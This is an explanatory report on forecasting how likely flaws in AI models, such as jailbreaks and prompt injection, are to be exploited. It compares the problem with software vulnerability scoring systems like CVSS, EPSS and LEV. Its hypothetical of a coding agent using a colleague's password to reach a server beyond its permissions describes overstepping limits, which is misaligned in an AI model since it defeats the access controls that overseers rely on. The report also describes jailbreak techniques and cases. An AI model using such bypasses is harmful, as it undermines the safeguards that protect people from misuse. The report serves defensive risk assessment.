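# Estimating how likely AI model flaws are to be exploited when real attacks are rarely observed

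## Severity, likelihood and the missing record of attacks on AI models

Exploitation likelihood is the probability that someone will use a given flaw for a malicious purpose within a stated period. In software security, researchers and vendors disclose tens of thousands of new flaws every year, attackers use a small share of them, and the people who maintain computer systems have to guess which. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have safeguards against dangerous uses, and outsiders keep finding ways around them. A developer who learns of a new workaround has to decide how quickly to respond and how many harmless requests to block as a side effect. Both decisions depend heavily on whether anyone with bad intentions will exploit the flaw, but there is hardly any public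 record of who exploited earlier flaws in AI models.

### Severity and likelihood in ordinary software

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to read, alter or disable what a system ought to protect. Publicly known vulnerabilities get a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and each entry is also called a CVE. The catalogue held about 260,000 entries in December 2024, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The numbers let a software vendor, a hospital's IT department and a company that monitors networks for attacks be sure they mean the same flaw.

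The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity, roughly how bad things could get if an attacker used it, from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores of 9.0 and above are critical. The base score combines the possible damage with the ease of the attack, which depends on whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, whether it requires an account on the system, and whether a victim must first do something, such as open a file. The base score doesn't account for how many people want to attack. "CVSS is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, the guidance page of the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes the scores. The database's analysts also assume the worst where information is missing and enter 10.0 if a vendor gives no details at all, so a 10.0 sometimes reflects only a lack of information.

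A flaw can be rated severe without any reported attacks. In October 2020 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2020-16898, nicknamed Bad Neighbor, a flaw in how Windows handles network traffic that could let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10. On the day of disclosure, the security company Rapid7 (2020) had no reports of exploitation in the wild, meaning against real targets. Three days later another company, Quarkslab, published a demonstration that crashed Windows machines, but this was not an attack on a real target. Rapid7's statement covers only one day, so it cannot rule out that someone quietly exploited the flaw afterwards. Claims that nobody has exploited a flaw typically have this weakness.

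Attackers, by contrast, exploited Heartbleed despite its low severity score. This 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a code library that encrypts a large part of web traffic, let remote attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including private encryption keys. It scored 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS. The security company AlienVault had observed 840 breaches related to Heartbleed by the time it wrote about the score, and the flaw's entry in the public database GCVE (2014) carries CISA's assessment of its exploitation as "active". The score was low because, as NVD notes beside it, version 2 rated the effect on the machine with the flaw and left each organisation to consider the value of the data that the machine protects. OpenSSL's developers drew up their own severity levels, and in *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) they wrote that people had "widely condemned" the CVSS score.

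Severity ratings carry some information about whether a flaw will be exploited, but not much. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compares CVSS ratings with a security company's record of exploits seen in the wild. In a random sample from NVD, drawn to match the CVSS characteristics of the exploited flaws, 48 of the 960 vulnerabilities rated medium or high (5%) appeared in that record, compared with 4 of the 289 rated low (1.4%). Higher ratings went with more exploitation, but anyone who rushed to fix everything rated medium or high would have spent 95% of the effort on flaws with no recorded attack. Among flaws included in exploit kits, the ready-made attack packages that criminals sell to one another, 76 of the 93 rated medium or high (82%) were in the record. This set is small and not a random sample, but someone had already put money into exploiting those flaws,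 which a severity score doesn't take into account.

Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit vary by source. Mell and Spring cite one study in which 5% of vulnerabilities had observed exploitation, while *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) quotes 2%. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities held 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all catalogued vulnerabilities. The share is low partly because CISA lists only flaws that matter to US government systems or critical infrastructure and that have a fix or workaround. Companies repair about 16% of their vulnerabilities in a month, which would be enough to cover the exploited ones if companies could reliably identify them.

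The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to help them pick by giving each CVE a probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, it does not estimate impact. CVSS and EPSS thus measure different things, and a sensible repair schedule needs both. US policy has moved the same way. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June tells federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer the others. Agencies must check, among other things, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw.

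### What counts as a flaw in an AI model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a bomb or a cyberattack, and a jailbreak adds text to the forbidden request so that the model answers anyway. A universal jailbreak uses the same added text for many requests, perhaps in unrelated fields, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites "Do Anything Now" as a universal jailbreak. In the early days of ChatGPT, users could add that prompt to almost any question and get an answer.

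Developers have since made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, though the advantage shifts between developers and attackers. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on a defence built by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and found only narrower jailbreaks, not a universal one. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two tests covered different companies' products, so they are not a clean before-and-after comparison. More importantly for estimating likelihood, both results come from testers, whose hours measure how hard a jailbreak is to find but not how interested criminals are in using it.

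Asking whether a model has such flaws does not help much either, because nearly all models have them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in a newsletter for security practitioners, describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every hostile prompt. The proof shows that gaps exist, but it covers both a gap that only a specialist finds after months of work and one that anybody can copy from a forum, and these differ greatly in how likely they are to be used.

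In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The user is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get round the rules. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes lists of common security risks, instead counts jailbreaking as a technique within prompt injection. It placed prompt injection first in the 2023 and 2025 editions of its list for LLM applications. According to Resilient Cyber, that ranking reflects the judgement of hundreds of security professionals. It is good evidence of what experts worry about, but it is not based on a count of attacks.

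Model misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised action that a model takes without being asked to, so it needs no attacker. For example, an engineer might tell a coding agent (a model that can run programs and change files by itself) to make a failing test pass, and the agent might find a colleague's password and use it to get into a server it has no permission to use. The likelihood to estimate is therefore that the behaviour occurs within some period or number of tasks, and attackers' motives are irrelevant.

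### Safeguards that the provider can change

Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer also runs classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger and block any that look suspicious. An attacker has to get past both the model's own training and the classifiers.

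The provider can retrain, tighten or loosen a classifier at any moment, and the change reaches every user at once. With ordinary software, a vendor can publish a fix and then wait months for customers to install it. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and their report led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Resilient Cyber, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified the figure. It applies to the reported technique, and a related method or an undocumented variation might succeed more often.

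An estimate of how likely a jailbreak is to be used against a particular model can be out of date within days, because the provider may change the system, often without outsiders knowing. Providers may also loosen safeguards. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and accepted that they would stop some harmless requests, and a provider that gets enough complaints about such blocks has a reason to relax them.

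Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, with or without classifiers, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. A jailbreak that works on one version will keep working for anyone who keeps that version. Many attackers will not need a jailbreak, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

### Ground truth, and why AI flaws have so little of it

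Ground truth is a trustworthy record of which flaws attackers exploited and which they did not. Without one, nobody can train a predictor on past cases or check its predictions against what happened later. Software security has a partial record because a few monitoring companies run sensors in their customers' networks that detect attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities and identify the flaw by its CVE number.

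Even in software security, which has sensors and a numbered catalogue of vulnerabilities, the record can show that a flaw has been exploited but not that it hasn't. Mell and Spring describe any flaw missing from a list of known exploited vulnerabilities as having "unknown status". Their own method estimates the chance that someone has observed a vulnerability's exploitation in the past, since "we cannot measure what we cannot see". They could not state their margin of error because the exploitation data needed to test the method is not public.

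Misuse of closed AI models takes place in private conversations on one company's servers, where no third party can monitor it. The provider may miss an abuse, or it may notice it and then publish the case, mention it in a yearly total, or keep it to itself for reasons of privacy, law or embarrassment. The chance that a real case is detected and then published is its reporting probability. When that probability is low, the absence of public cases is nearly worthless as evidence that a flaw isn't being exploited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use a jailbreak in 20 separate cases in a year and that each case has a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The probability that none becomes public is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Real cases are not independent, because a provider with a policy of publishing nothing would keep all 20 from the public.

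A provider that reads a conversation may still be unable to tell whether it shows an attack. Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a piece of code and prove they are real could be an attacker or a defender. In the Fable 5 case, the Amazon researchers had reportedly prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. Officials saw a threat to national security, while Anthropic saw a borderline case of routine defensive work that, according to its own tests, much weaker models could also do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that interpretation, but the disagreement was over how to interpret known behaviour, so a fuller log would not have settled it.

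Counting the requests that classifiers block does not make up for the missing record of attacks, because the provider sets the classifiers strictly enough to stop many innocent requests too. The Resilient Cyber article describes one such block, which happened while its writer was using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks. In a log, that block might look much the same as one that stopped a real attempt at misuse.

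The harm from an attack on an AI model usually appears far from the chat. Heartbleed attackers sent data to the vulnerable server, where a sensor could detect it. A fraudulent letter written with a jailbroken model arrives in someone's inbox with nothing in it to identify the model or the jailbreak. To connect them, an investigator would have to suspect a link and then examine the sender's computer or the provider's logs. Prompt injection leaves somewhat better traces because the hidden instructions remain in a page or email until someone deletes them, but their presence doesn't show that any model followed them.

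When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is not even a provider's log of the requests. Criminals who know this have a reason to prefer such models for their worst work, so as open-weight models improve, providers may see a smaller share of misuse even if misuse does not fall.

For now, analysts mostly fill the gap by analogy. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a framework for assessing the risks of systems built on LLMs, starts from CVEs that resemble each threat and reuses the part of their CVSS scores that measures ease of attack. If several CVEs fit, the analyst uses the worst. If none does, the analyst looks for CVEs with a similar point of entry and similar preconditions, such as a failure to keep different users' cached data apart, then adapts their scores and records the reasons. The framework then combines the scores along the steps of an attack,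 using the easiest route's score where the attacker has a choice and the hardest step's score where every step is needed. The procedure is orderly and others can check it, but it uses no record of attacks on LLMs, so it estimates ease of attack only from scores given to similar flaws.

Whether anyone could build something like EPSS for AI flaws therefore depends partly on which flaws count as the same flaw, who could record their use, and how many recorded cases a predictor would need. If that data cannot be collected, a developer who receives a new jailbreak report must still choose between an emergency change and a routine one next month. The developer needs to know whether the scattered evidence can support, in place of a daily score, a rough range, an upper limit, or only the judgement that one flaw is more likely than another to attract attackers.

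## How EPSS predicts exploitation and what data it needs

The first version of EPSS, described by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a vulnerability within twelve months of its public disclosure. Its formula was simple enough for a security team to use in a spreadsheet. In 2020 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) set up a working group to develop EPSS further, and the group moved to machine learning in 2022. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 in detail, and the later versions build on its design. Empirical Security now generates the scores that FIRST publishes, according to its technical documentation, *EPSS Models*. The company released version 5 in June 2026.

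### From a catalogue number to a daily probability

EPSS scores each CVE separately. It combines one company's sensor log, attack code from a public archive and a description from a government database into a single record under the flaw's CVE number. Version 3 used 192,035 such records, covering every CVE catalogued up to the end of 2022.

To learn from these records, the model needs an outcome, or label, for each flaw. For version 3, the labels came from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. These organisations run intrusion-detection devices, which compare network traffic with the patterns of known attacks, and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Other partners have joined since, including F5 Labs, the research arm of a network-security company, which contributes records of internet-wide scanning and attempted exploitation.

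For each CVE and each day, the label is 1 if at least one partner recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. From July 2016 to December 2022, the partners recorded attempts for 6.4 million pairs of a CVE and a day, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the catalogue. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers, and that the company now collects evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

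The model predicts the label from features, which are facts about the flaw available on the day of the prediction. Version 3 has 1,477 of them. Most record which vendor's product has the flaw (1,096 features), what kind of programming weakness caused it (188) or which phrases appear in its description (147). Others include the CVSS metrics, the flaw's age, the number of recent Twitter posts about it, and whether common security-testing tools can scan for it. Three features record whether someone has published working attack code on Exploit-DB (a public archive), on GitHub (a code-hosting site) or in Metasploit (a free toolkit for testing attacks). Published code existed for 24,133 CVEs, about twice as many as had any recorded exploitation, so publication alone does not prove that attackers will exploit a flaw.

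Jacobs and colleagues also measured how much each input contributed to the scores. As a group, the features for published exploit code contributed most. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the flaw's catalogue entry, followed by the phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution". The number of references mostly reflects how much attention a flaw has received, and it predicts exploitation because attackers and defenders tend to notice the same flaws.

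Version 1 used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Later versions use gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts flaws through a series of tests (whether exploit code exists, whether the flaw is more than a year old) and gives each final group a value. The algorithm builds the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their values. Unlike a weighted sum, the trees can capture combinations of features, such as exploit code that matters more when the flaw is reachable over the internet. Jacobs and colleagues tried a neural network on the same data, and it did slightly worse.

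Since version 2, EPSS has predicted exploitation over the next 30 days instead of the next twelve months. Members of the working group had told the developers that a twelve-month forecast was of little use for deciding what to fix in the next round of patches. To test version 3, the developers trained it on a year of data ending in October 2022, scored every CVE as it stood on 1 December, and checked which flaws had recorded exploitation up to 30 December. The gap between training and testing kept data from the test period out of the training set.

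EPSS recalculates its scores every day. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists new exploit code, shifts in exploitation activity and revised information about the flaw among the reasons a score may change. A CVSS base score normally stays the same after exploit code appears.

EPSS's developers also check that its scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of flaws with a score of 0.10 should be exploited in the following 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues plotted predicted against observed frequencies and found that the two matched closely. They also reported a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if exploited, 0 if not), so lower is better. Because exploitation is rare, even a forecast that gives every flaw the same probability can get a low Brier score. Just under 8,000 of the 192,035 CVEs had recorded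 exploitation that month, so giving each one a probability of 4.2% would have scored about 0.040.

The score is the probability that some partner's sensors, somewhere, will record an attempt. If a hospital finds a flaw with a score of 0.30 in its network, its own chance of an attack on that flaw may be much lower than 30%, or somewhat higher if criminals are interested in hospitals. The score also depends on which records the builders use. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of versions 3 and 4, found that the same score threshold flagged a different share of flaws in the new version, and attributed the shift mainly to the new data on malware.

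### Coverage, efficiency and the current version

A team that repairs only some of its flaws wants to know how many exploited flaws its selection rule misses and how much work the rule wastes. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flagged. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited.

In an invented example, attackers exploit 250 of 10,000 flaws in the next month. A severity rule flags 5,500 flaws and catches 190 of the 250. Its coverage is 190/250, or 76%, and its efficiency is 190/5,500, or about 3.5%. A predictor flags 500 flaws and catches 170, so its coverage is 68% and its efficiency is 34%. The severity rule catches 20 more exploited flaws but requires 5,000 more repairs, or 250 for each additional exploited flaw. A team with unlimited staff would choose the severity rule, but a team that can repair only 500 flaws a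 month cannot follow it. If that team picked 500 of the 5,500 at random, it would catch about 17 exploited flaws.

Accuracy, the share of flaws classified correctly, is misleading here. The predictor in the example classifies 95.9% of the flaws correctly, while a rule that never flags anything classifies 97.5% correctly, because 97.5% of the flaws are not exploited.

Jacobs and colleagues measured the coverage and efficiency of several rules, using the state of every CVE on 1 December 2022 and the exploitation recorded over the next 30 days.

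| What a team would repair | Share of all CVEs | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw that needs no account on the system | about 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS version 3 scores, same number of flaws | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS version 3 score of 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Flaws with an attack module in Metasploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
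| CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

For the same amount of work, EPSS identified well over twice as many exploited flaws as CVSS. The model's developers ran this test and checked its predictions against records from the same sensor networks that had supplied its training data. The result therefore shows that EPSS predicts what those sensors will record, but it cannot show how well EPSS predicts attacks they miss.

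Any single row of the table depends on where the team sets its threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, analysts sort all flaws by score and lower the threshold step by step, from flagging only the top flaw to flagging everything. They plot efficiency against coverage at each step, and the area under the resulting curve is the average efficiency across all levels of coverage. A model that ranks every exploited flaw above every unexploited one gets 1.0. A random ranking gets roughly the share of flaws that attackers exploited, because its efficiency stays near that share at every threshold.

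*EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security's announcement of the current version, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data from May 2026, an improvement of 23%. It says a random guess would score around 0.025. The announcement doesn't name its measure, but the description fits the area under this curve. The company credits the gain to better modelling, better calibration and a better classifier for spotting published exploit code. Version 5 covers all published CVEs, of which there are more than 318,000.

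These figures come from the company that builds the model and sells support for it. Outsiders can download every score but cannot easily repeat the test. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its source code. Version 5 scored 0.633, while version 3 scored 0.779 on data from December 2022, but version 5 isn't necessarily worse. Its test used different months, a larger catalogue and different exploitation records, which all affect the result.

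### Does severity predict exploitation?

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found only a weak link between severity scores and exploitation in matched samples of vulnerabilities, which suggests that a separate predictor such as EPSS is needed. They borrowed their design from medical research on smoking and lung cancer, treating 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had recorded in real attacks as the "patients". They also checked how well the scores sorted all 49,599 entries in the National Vulnerability Database.

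Allodi and Massacci treated a CVSS score of 6 or higher as a positive test for exploitation. In the National Vulnerability Database, 78.7% of the exploited flaws tested positive, so the test missed about one in five. Only 44.4% of the flaws with no recorded exploitation tested negative, so more than half of them were false alarms. They estimated that repairing flaws based on CVSS alone would reduce risk by about 3%. Published attack code was also a weak sign of exploitation for flaws outside the exploit kits. Symantec's record included 4% of the flaws that had such code but were in no kit, compared with 2% of the rest.

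Symantec's record shows whether an exploit existed but not how many attacks used it, and it leaves out attacks by individual hackers on particular companies. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been real attacks that Symantec didn't record, so the true specificity of CVSS may be a little better than 44.4%.

Ten years later, with more sensors and a newer version of CVSS, the result was much the same. Jacobs and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.051 for the CVSS base score in December 2022. A random ranking would have scored about 0.04 that month, so CVSS did only slightly better than chance. CVSS still contributes something to EPSS, which uses its component metrics as features alongside many others.

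*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compares four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months and finds that their scores agree very little. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that CISA later added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities had ever scored above 50% on EPSS beforehand. CVSS, in contrast, tended to give higher scores to flaws that later turned out to be exploited.

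The study gives good reason not to wait for an EPSS score of 50% before acting on a flaw, but it doesn't establish that CVSS is the better predictor. A 50% threshold is strict for such a rare event, and Jacobs and colleagues reached 82% coverage in their own test with a threshold of 8.8%. High CVSS scores for exploited flaws are also of little use to a team if thousands of other flaws have high scores too. The study tests EPSS against CISA's list, while EPSS predicts what sensors will record. That list covered only 5.9% of the flaws with recorded activity in December 2022, so the list and the sensor data measure largely different things.

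### Attacks that the sensors miss, and scores that rise late

A detection device can only report an attack that matches a pattern someone has written for it, so a flaw with no pattern keeps its label of 0 even if attackers exploit it every day. Most of the devices in the version 3 data sat at the internet-facing edge of company networks. They were good at detecting mass attacks over the network but poor at detecting attacks on medical devices, cars or factory equipment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a flaw in the keyless entry systems of certain cars, which an attacker would exploit by radio in a car park and a network sensor would never record. The sensors also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers testing for the same flaw. Jacobs and colleagues believed that researchers accounted for little of the activity, but they had no reliable way to measure it.

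EPSS can score only flaws that have a CVE number. The earlier spreadsheet version could score an undisclosed flaw if someone typed in its characteristics, but the developers gave up this ability when they moved to a central model. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, points out that requiring a CVE number makes EPSS of little use to software suppliers and many bug bounty programmes. They have to prioritise flaws that are not yet public, or problems such as misconfigured systems that never get a number.

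For some flaws, the score rises only after attacks have begun. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* follows the scores of flaws that CISA added to its list over six months, and 89% of the movement in those scores after listing came in the first three days. Nucleus Security, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, concludes that EPSS more often confirms exploitation than warns of it. There were exceptions, such as a flaw in HPE OneView, a server-management product, whose score rose sharply before CISA listed it, when no exploitation had been confirmed.

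Part of this delay is probably built into the model. Version 3 includes a flaw's presence on CISA's list as a feature, so a new listing can raise the score directly. If later versions keep that feature, the listing itself caused some of the jump that Nucleus Security measured. The study also covers only flaws that CISA eventually listed, not others that the sensors recorded under attack.

The developers deliberately exclude the sensors' record of past attacks from the features. FIRST's explanation, which Mell and Spring reproduce, is that the record shows which flaws are known to have been exploited but leaves the status of the others unknown, and the model would treat those as safe. When the developers tried including the record, past exploitation became such a strong signal that the other features hardly mattered, and every flaw without a recorded attack got a low score. EPSS would then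 have predicted mainly that known attacks would continue. FIRST advises using evidence of exploitation where it exists and EPSS where it doesn't.

If most companies ignored flaws with low EPSS scores, attackers would have a reason to use those flaws. Attackers could also try to manipulate the scores through public inputs such as posts and code repositories. As of 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that either had happened.

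### Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities and the LEV metric

Some security companies keep lists similar to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), and theirs may have a wider scope. An entry normally stays on a KEV list permanently, so the list shows that a flaw was exploited at some point but doesn't give the probability that it will be exploited next month. In the test by Jacobs and colleagues, nearly half of the flaws on CISA's list had no recorded exploitation in December 2022. Attackers had probably stopped exploiting some of them, and may have been exploiting others in ways that the sensors didn't detect.

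No list can include exploitation that its owner hasn't heard of. Mell and Spring's metric for past exploitation, which they proposed in May 2025 and call Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), can indicate how many flaws are missing. It works from a flaw's past EPSS scores. The method divides the time since the flaw's first score into windows of 30 days and takes the score from the first day of each window:

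LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ × d/30)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the EPSS scores and d is the number of days in the last window, which may be shorter than 30. Each bracket is the probability that nobody observes exploitation in one window. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that nobody has observed it in any window, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability that somebody has.

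Take invented scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with a last window of only 15 days, so that the last score counts as 0.10. The LEV value is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.23. Small scores add up over a longer period. Mell and Spring give the real example of CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a plug-in for the website software WordPress. Its score never exceeded 0.16 in 20 windows, but its LEV value was 0.70.

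Mell and Spring write the formula with "≥" because they consider the result a lower bound. They argue that EPSS scores are too low because they ignore past exploitation, which makes future exploitation more likely. But each bracket after the first should contain the probability of exploitation given that nobody has observed any so far, and for a flaw with no history of attacks, an EPSS score may well be too high.

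Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of a certain kind of flaw are attacked every month and 95% never are, and that EPSS cannot tell them apart. It correctly gives each flaw a score of 0.05 every month. After 20 months the LEV formula gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, although the true probability that one of these flaws has been attacked is still 0.05. Real flaws fall somewhere between this case and one where attacks in each month are completely independent of those in other months. Mell and Spring list wrongly assuming independence as a possible source of error.

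Mell and Spring's results should be read with that in mind. For CVEs published since March 2023, when version 3 scores began, the formula implies that attackers exploited 1.5%. For the whole catalogue it implies 14.6%, but that figure relies on older, less accurate scores and includes flaws with many missing scores. LEV also found several hundred flaws with a probability close to 1, many of which were not on the KEV lists they checked. Those flaws are worth investigating, whatever the exact probability. LEV cannot replace the lists, because even with a threshold as low as 0.1 it identified at most 60% of the flaws on CISA's list.

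### The conditions that make EPSS possible

EPSS depends on six conditions, which flaws in AI models may not meet:

- Flaws have stable identifiers. The sensor companies, the archives of exploit code and the vulnerability databases all use the same CVE number, and without it nobody could match an attack to the features of the flaw.
- There are many cases. Version 3 learned from a catalogue of 192,035 flaws. With only a few dozen, a model with 1,477 features would mostly learn coincidences.
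- Someone observes the positives. Sensors recorded exploitation of 12,243 flaws, with dates, and the dates make it possible to train on one period and test on the next.
- The negatives are plausible. If a worldwide sensor network knows the attack pattern and records nothing for years, mass attackers are probably not using the flaw.
- Informative features are available before the attack. Published exploit code, the vendor and the type of flaw all say something about which flaws attackers will choose, and anyone can look them up for a new CVE.
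- The past resembles the future. Attackers keep returning to similar products and similar weaknesses, though not indefinitely. The accuracy of version 3 declined slightly over the two years before version 4 replaced it, and each new version has to learn from more recent attacks.

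## Choosing the flaw, the event and the period to predict

EPSS scores are comparable because they all estimate the probability of the same event, recorded exploitation activity within 30 days, for flaws identified by CVE numbers. A claim that a new jailbreak has a 20% chance of exploitation is much vaguer. It could cover one prompt or every prompt that works the same way, a hobbyist's attempt or a completed fraud, and a week or the whole life of the model. The right probability could be close to 0 or close to 1 depending on these choices.

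### What counts as one flaw

The narrowest unit is an exact prompt. A provider can search its logs for it automatically, and matches are unambiguous, but changing a few words creates a new unit with no history. A technique family, a group of jailbreaks that work by the same principle, is broader and still covers reworded prompts. An analyst can also limit the family to one version of one model. The broadest unit is a kind of harmful capability, such as getting ransomware code from a model by any method.

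In an invented example, a provider confirms 240 malicious uses of jailbreaks in a year. If the attackers used 200 different prompts, most prompts have a single case and may never appear again. If the prompts belong to 12 technique families, each family has 20 cases on average. Dividing each family by ten model versions gives 120 combinations, with an average of two cases each. Grouping the 240 cases by four harmful capabilities instead gives an average of 60 per capability.

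Sixty cases are enough to estimate a rough rate, but the rate is the same for every bug report about that capability. If researchers report three ways to get ransomware code, the developer cannot use a forecast for ransomware to decide which to fix first. A forecast for each exact prompt could help rank them, but there would be no past cases to base it on.

A CVE number lies between these extremes, since it covers every exploit for one weakness in one product. The closest equivalent for AI is one technique family on one model version. That combination is specific enough for ranking reports, and although it has few cases of its own, an analyst can start from the family's record on other versions. The broader capability unit suits budget decisions, such as how much to spend on classifiers against ransomware.

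CERT/CC has assigned vulnerability numbers both to a flaw in one model and to flaws shared by several vendors. In January 2025 it gave the number VU#733789 to a jailbreak of a single model, in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) put two jailbreaks under one number, VU#667211, because almost identical wording worked on many companies' services. It listed eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. DeepSeek, which develops one of the services, replied that it considered the first jailbreak a traditional one and not an architectural vulnerability. A forecast for a multi-vendor flaw therefore covers companies that disagree about whether they have the flaw and that will fix it at different times.

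0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, also rates techniques across vendors. The score in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, the share of forbidden subjects for 30%, and the quality of the answers for 30%. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores about 6.9. The score includes no data on whether attackers use the technique.

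Bug reports need enough detail to match whichever unit an analyst picks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. An analyst counting cases per model version from such reports would have to guess the version for many of them.

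### What counts as exploitation

The event can be an attempt, a successful bypass, a bypass with malicious intent, or a harm that followed. Here is an invented month of logs for one technique family on one model:

| Event | Invented count | What it takes to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to use the technique | 40,000 | A classifier that recognises the technique |
| Successful bypass | 1,200 | A reviewer with a definition of forbidden output |
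| Bypass with malicious intent | 30 | An investigator who examines the whole account |
| Harm that followed | 1 | Someone who traces the harm back to the model |

If the next month is similar, the chance of at least one attempt is practically 100%. The same is true of successful and malicious bypasses. The chance of at least one harm is about 63%, assuming harms occur independently at an average of one a month. Forecasting "at least one attempt" would therefore give every well-known technique the same score. For events this common, it is better to forecast a number, such as how many accounts will use the technique.

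EPSS can count attempts, even failed ones, because most CVEs never attract a recorded attempt. CISA uses a similar rule for its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that failed attacks on decoy machines count, while scanning, demonstrations and research do not. But anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot for free, and many people do so out of curiosity. A provider that followed CISA's rule would have to separate curious users from attackers, which would still mean investigating users' intentions.

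A prediction needs to define a successful bypass and specify who will judge whether one occurred. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are likely because the classifiers also block harmless requests, so someone can get past one without obtaining anything dangerous.

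One solution is to define a successful bypass by the model's output. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use, and benign use. A forecast could count a bypass only if the answer falls into one of the first two categories. Anthropic says the classifiers may change, so the forecast should give the date of the list it uses. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers also have a reason to judge their own failures leniently. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them. They want outside experts to be able to overrule a developer's rating.

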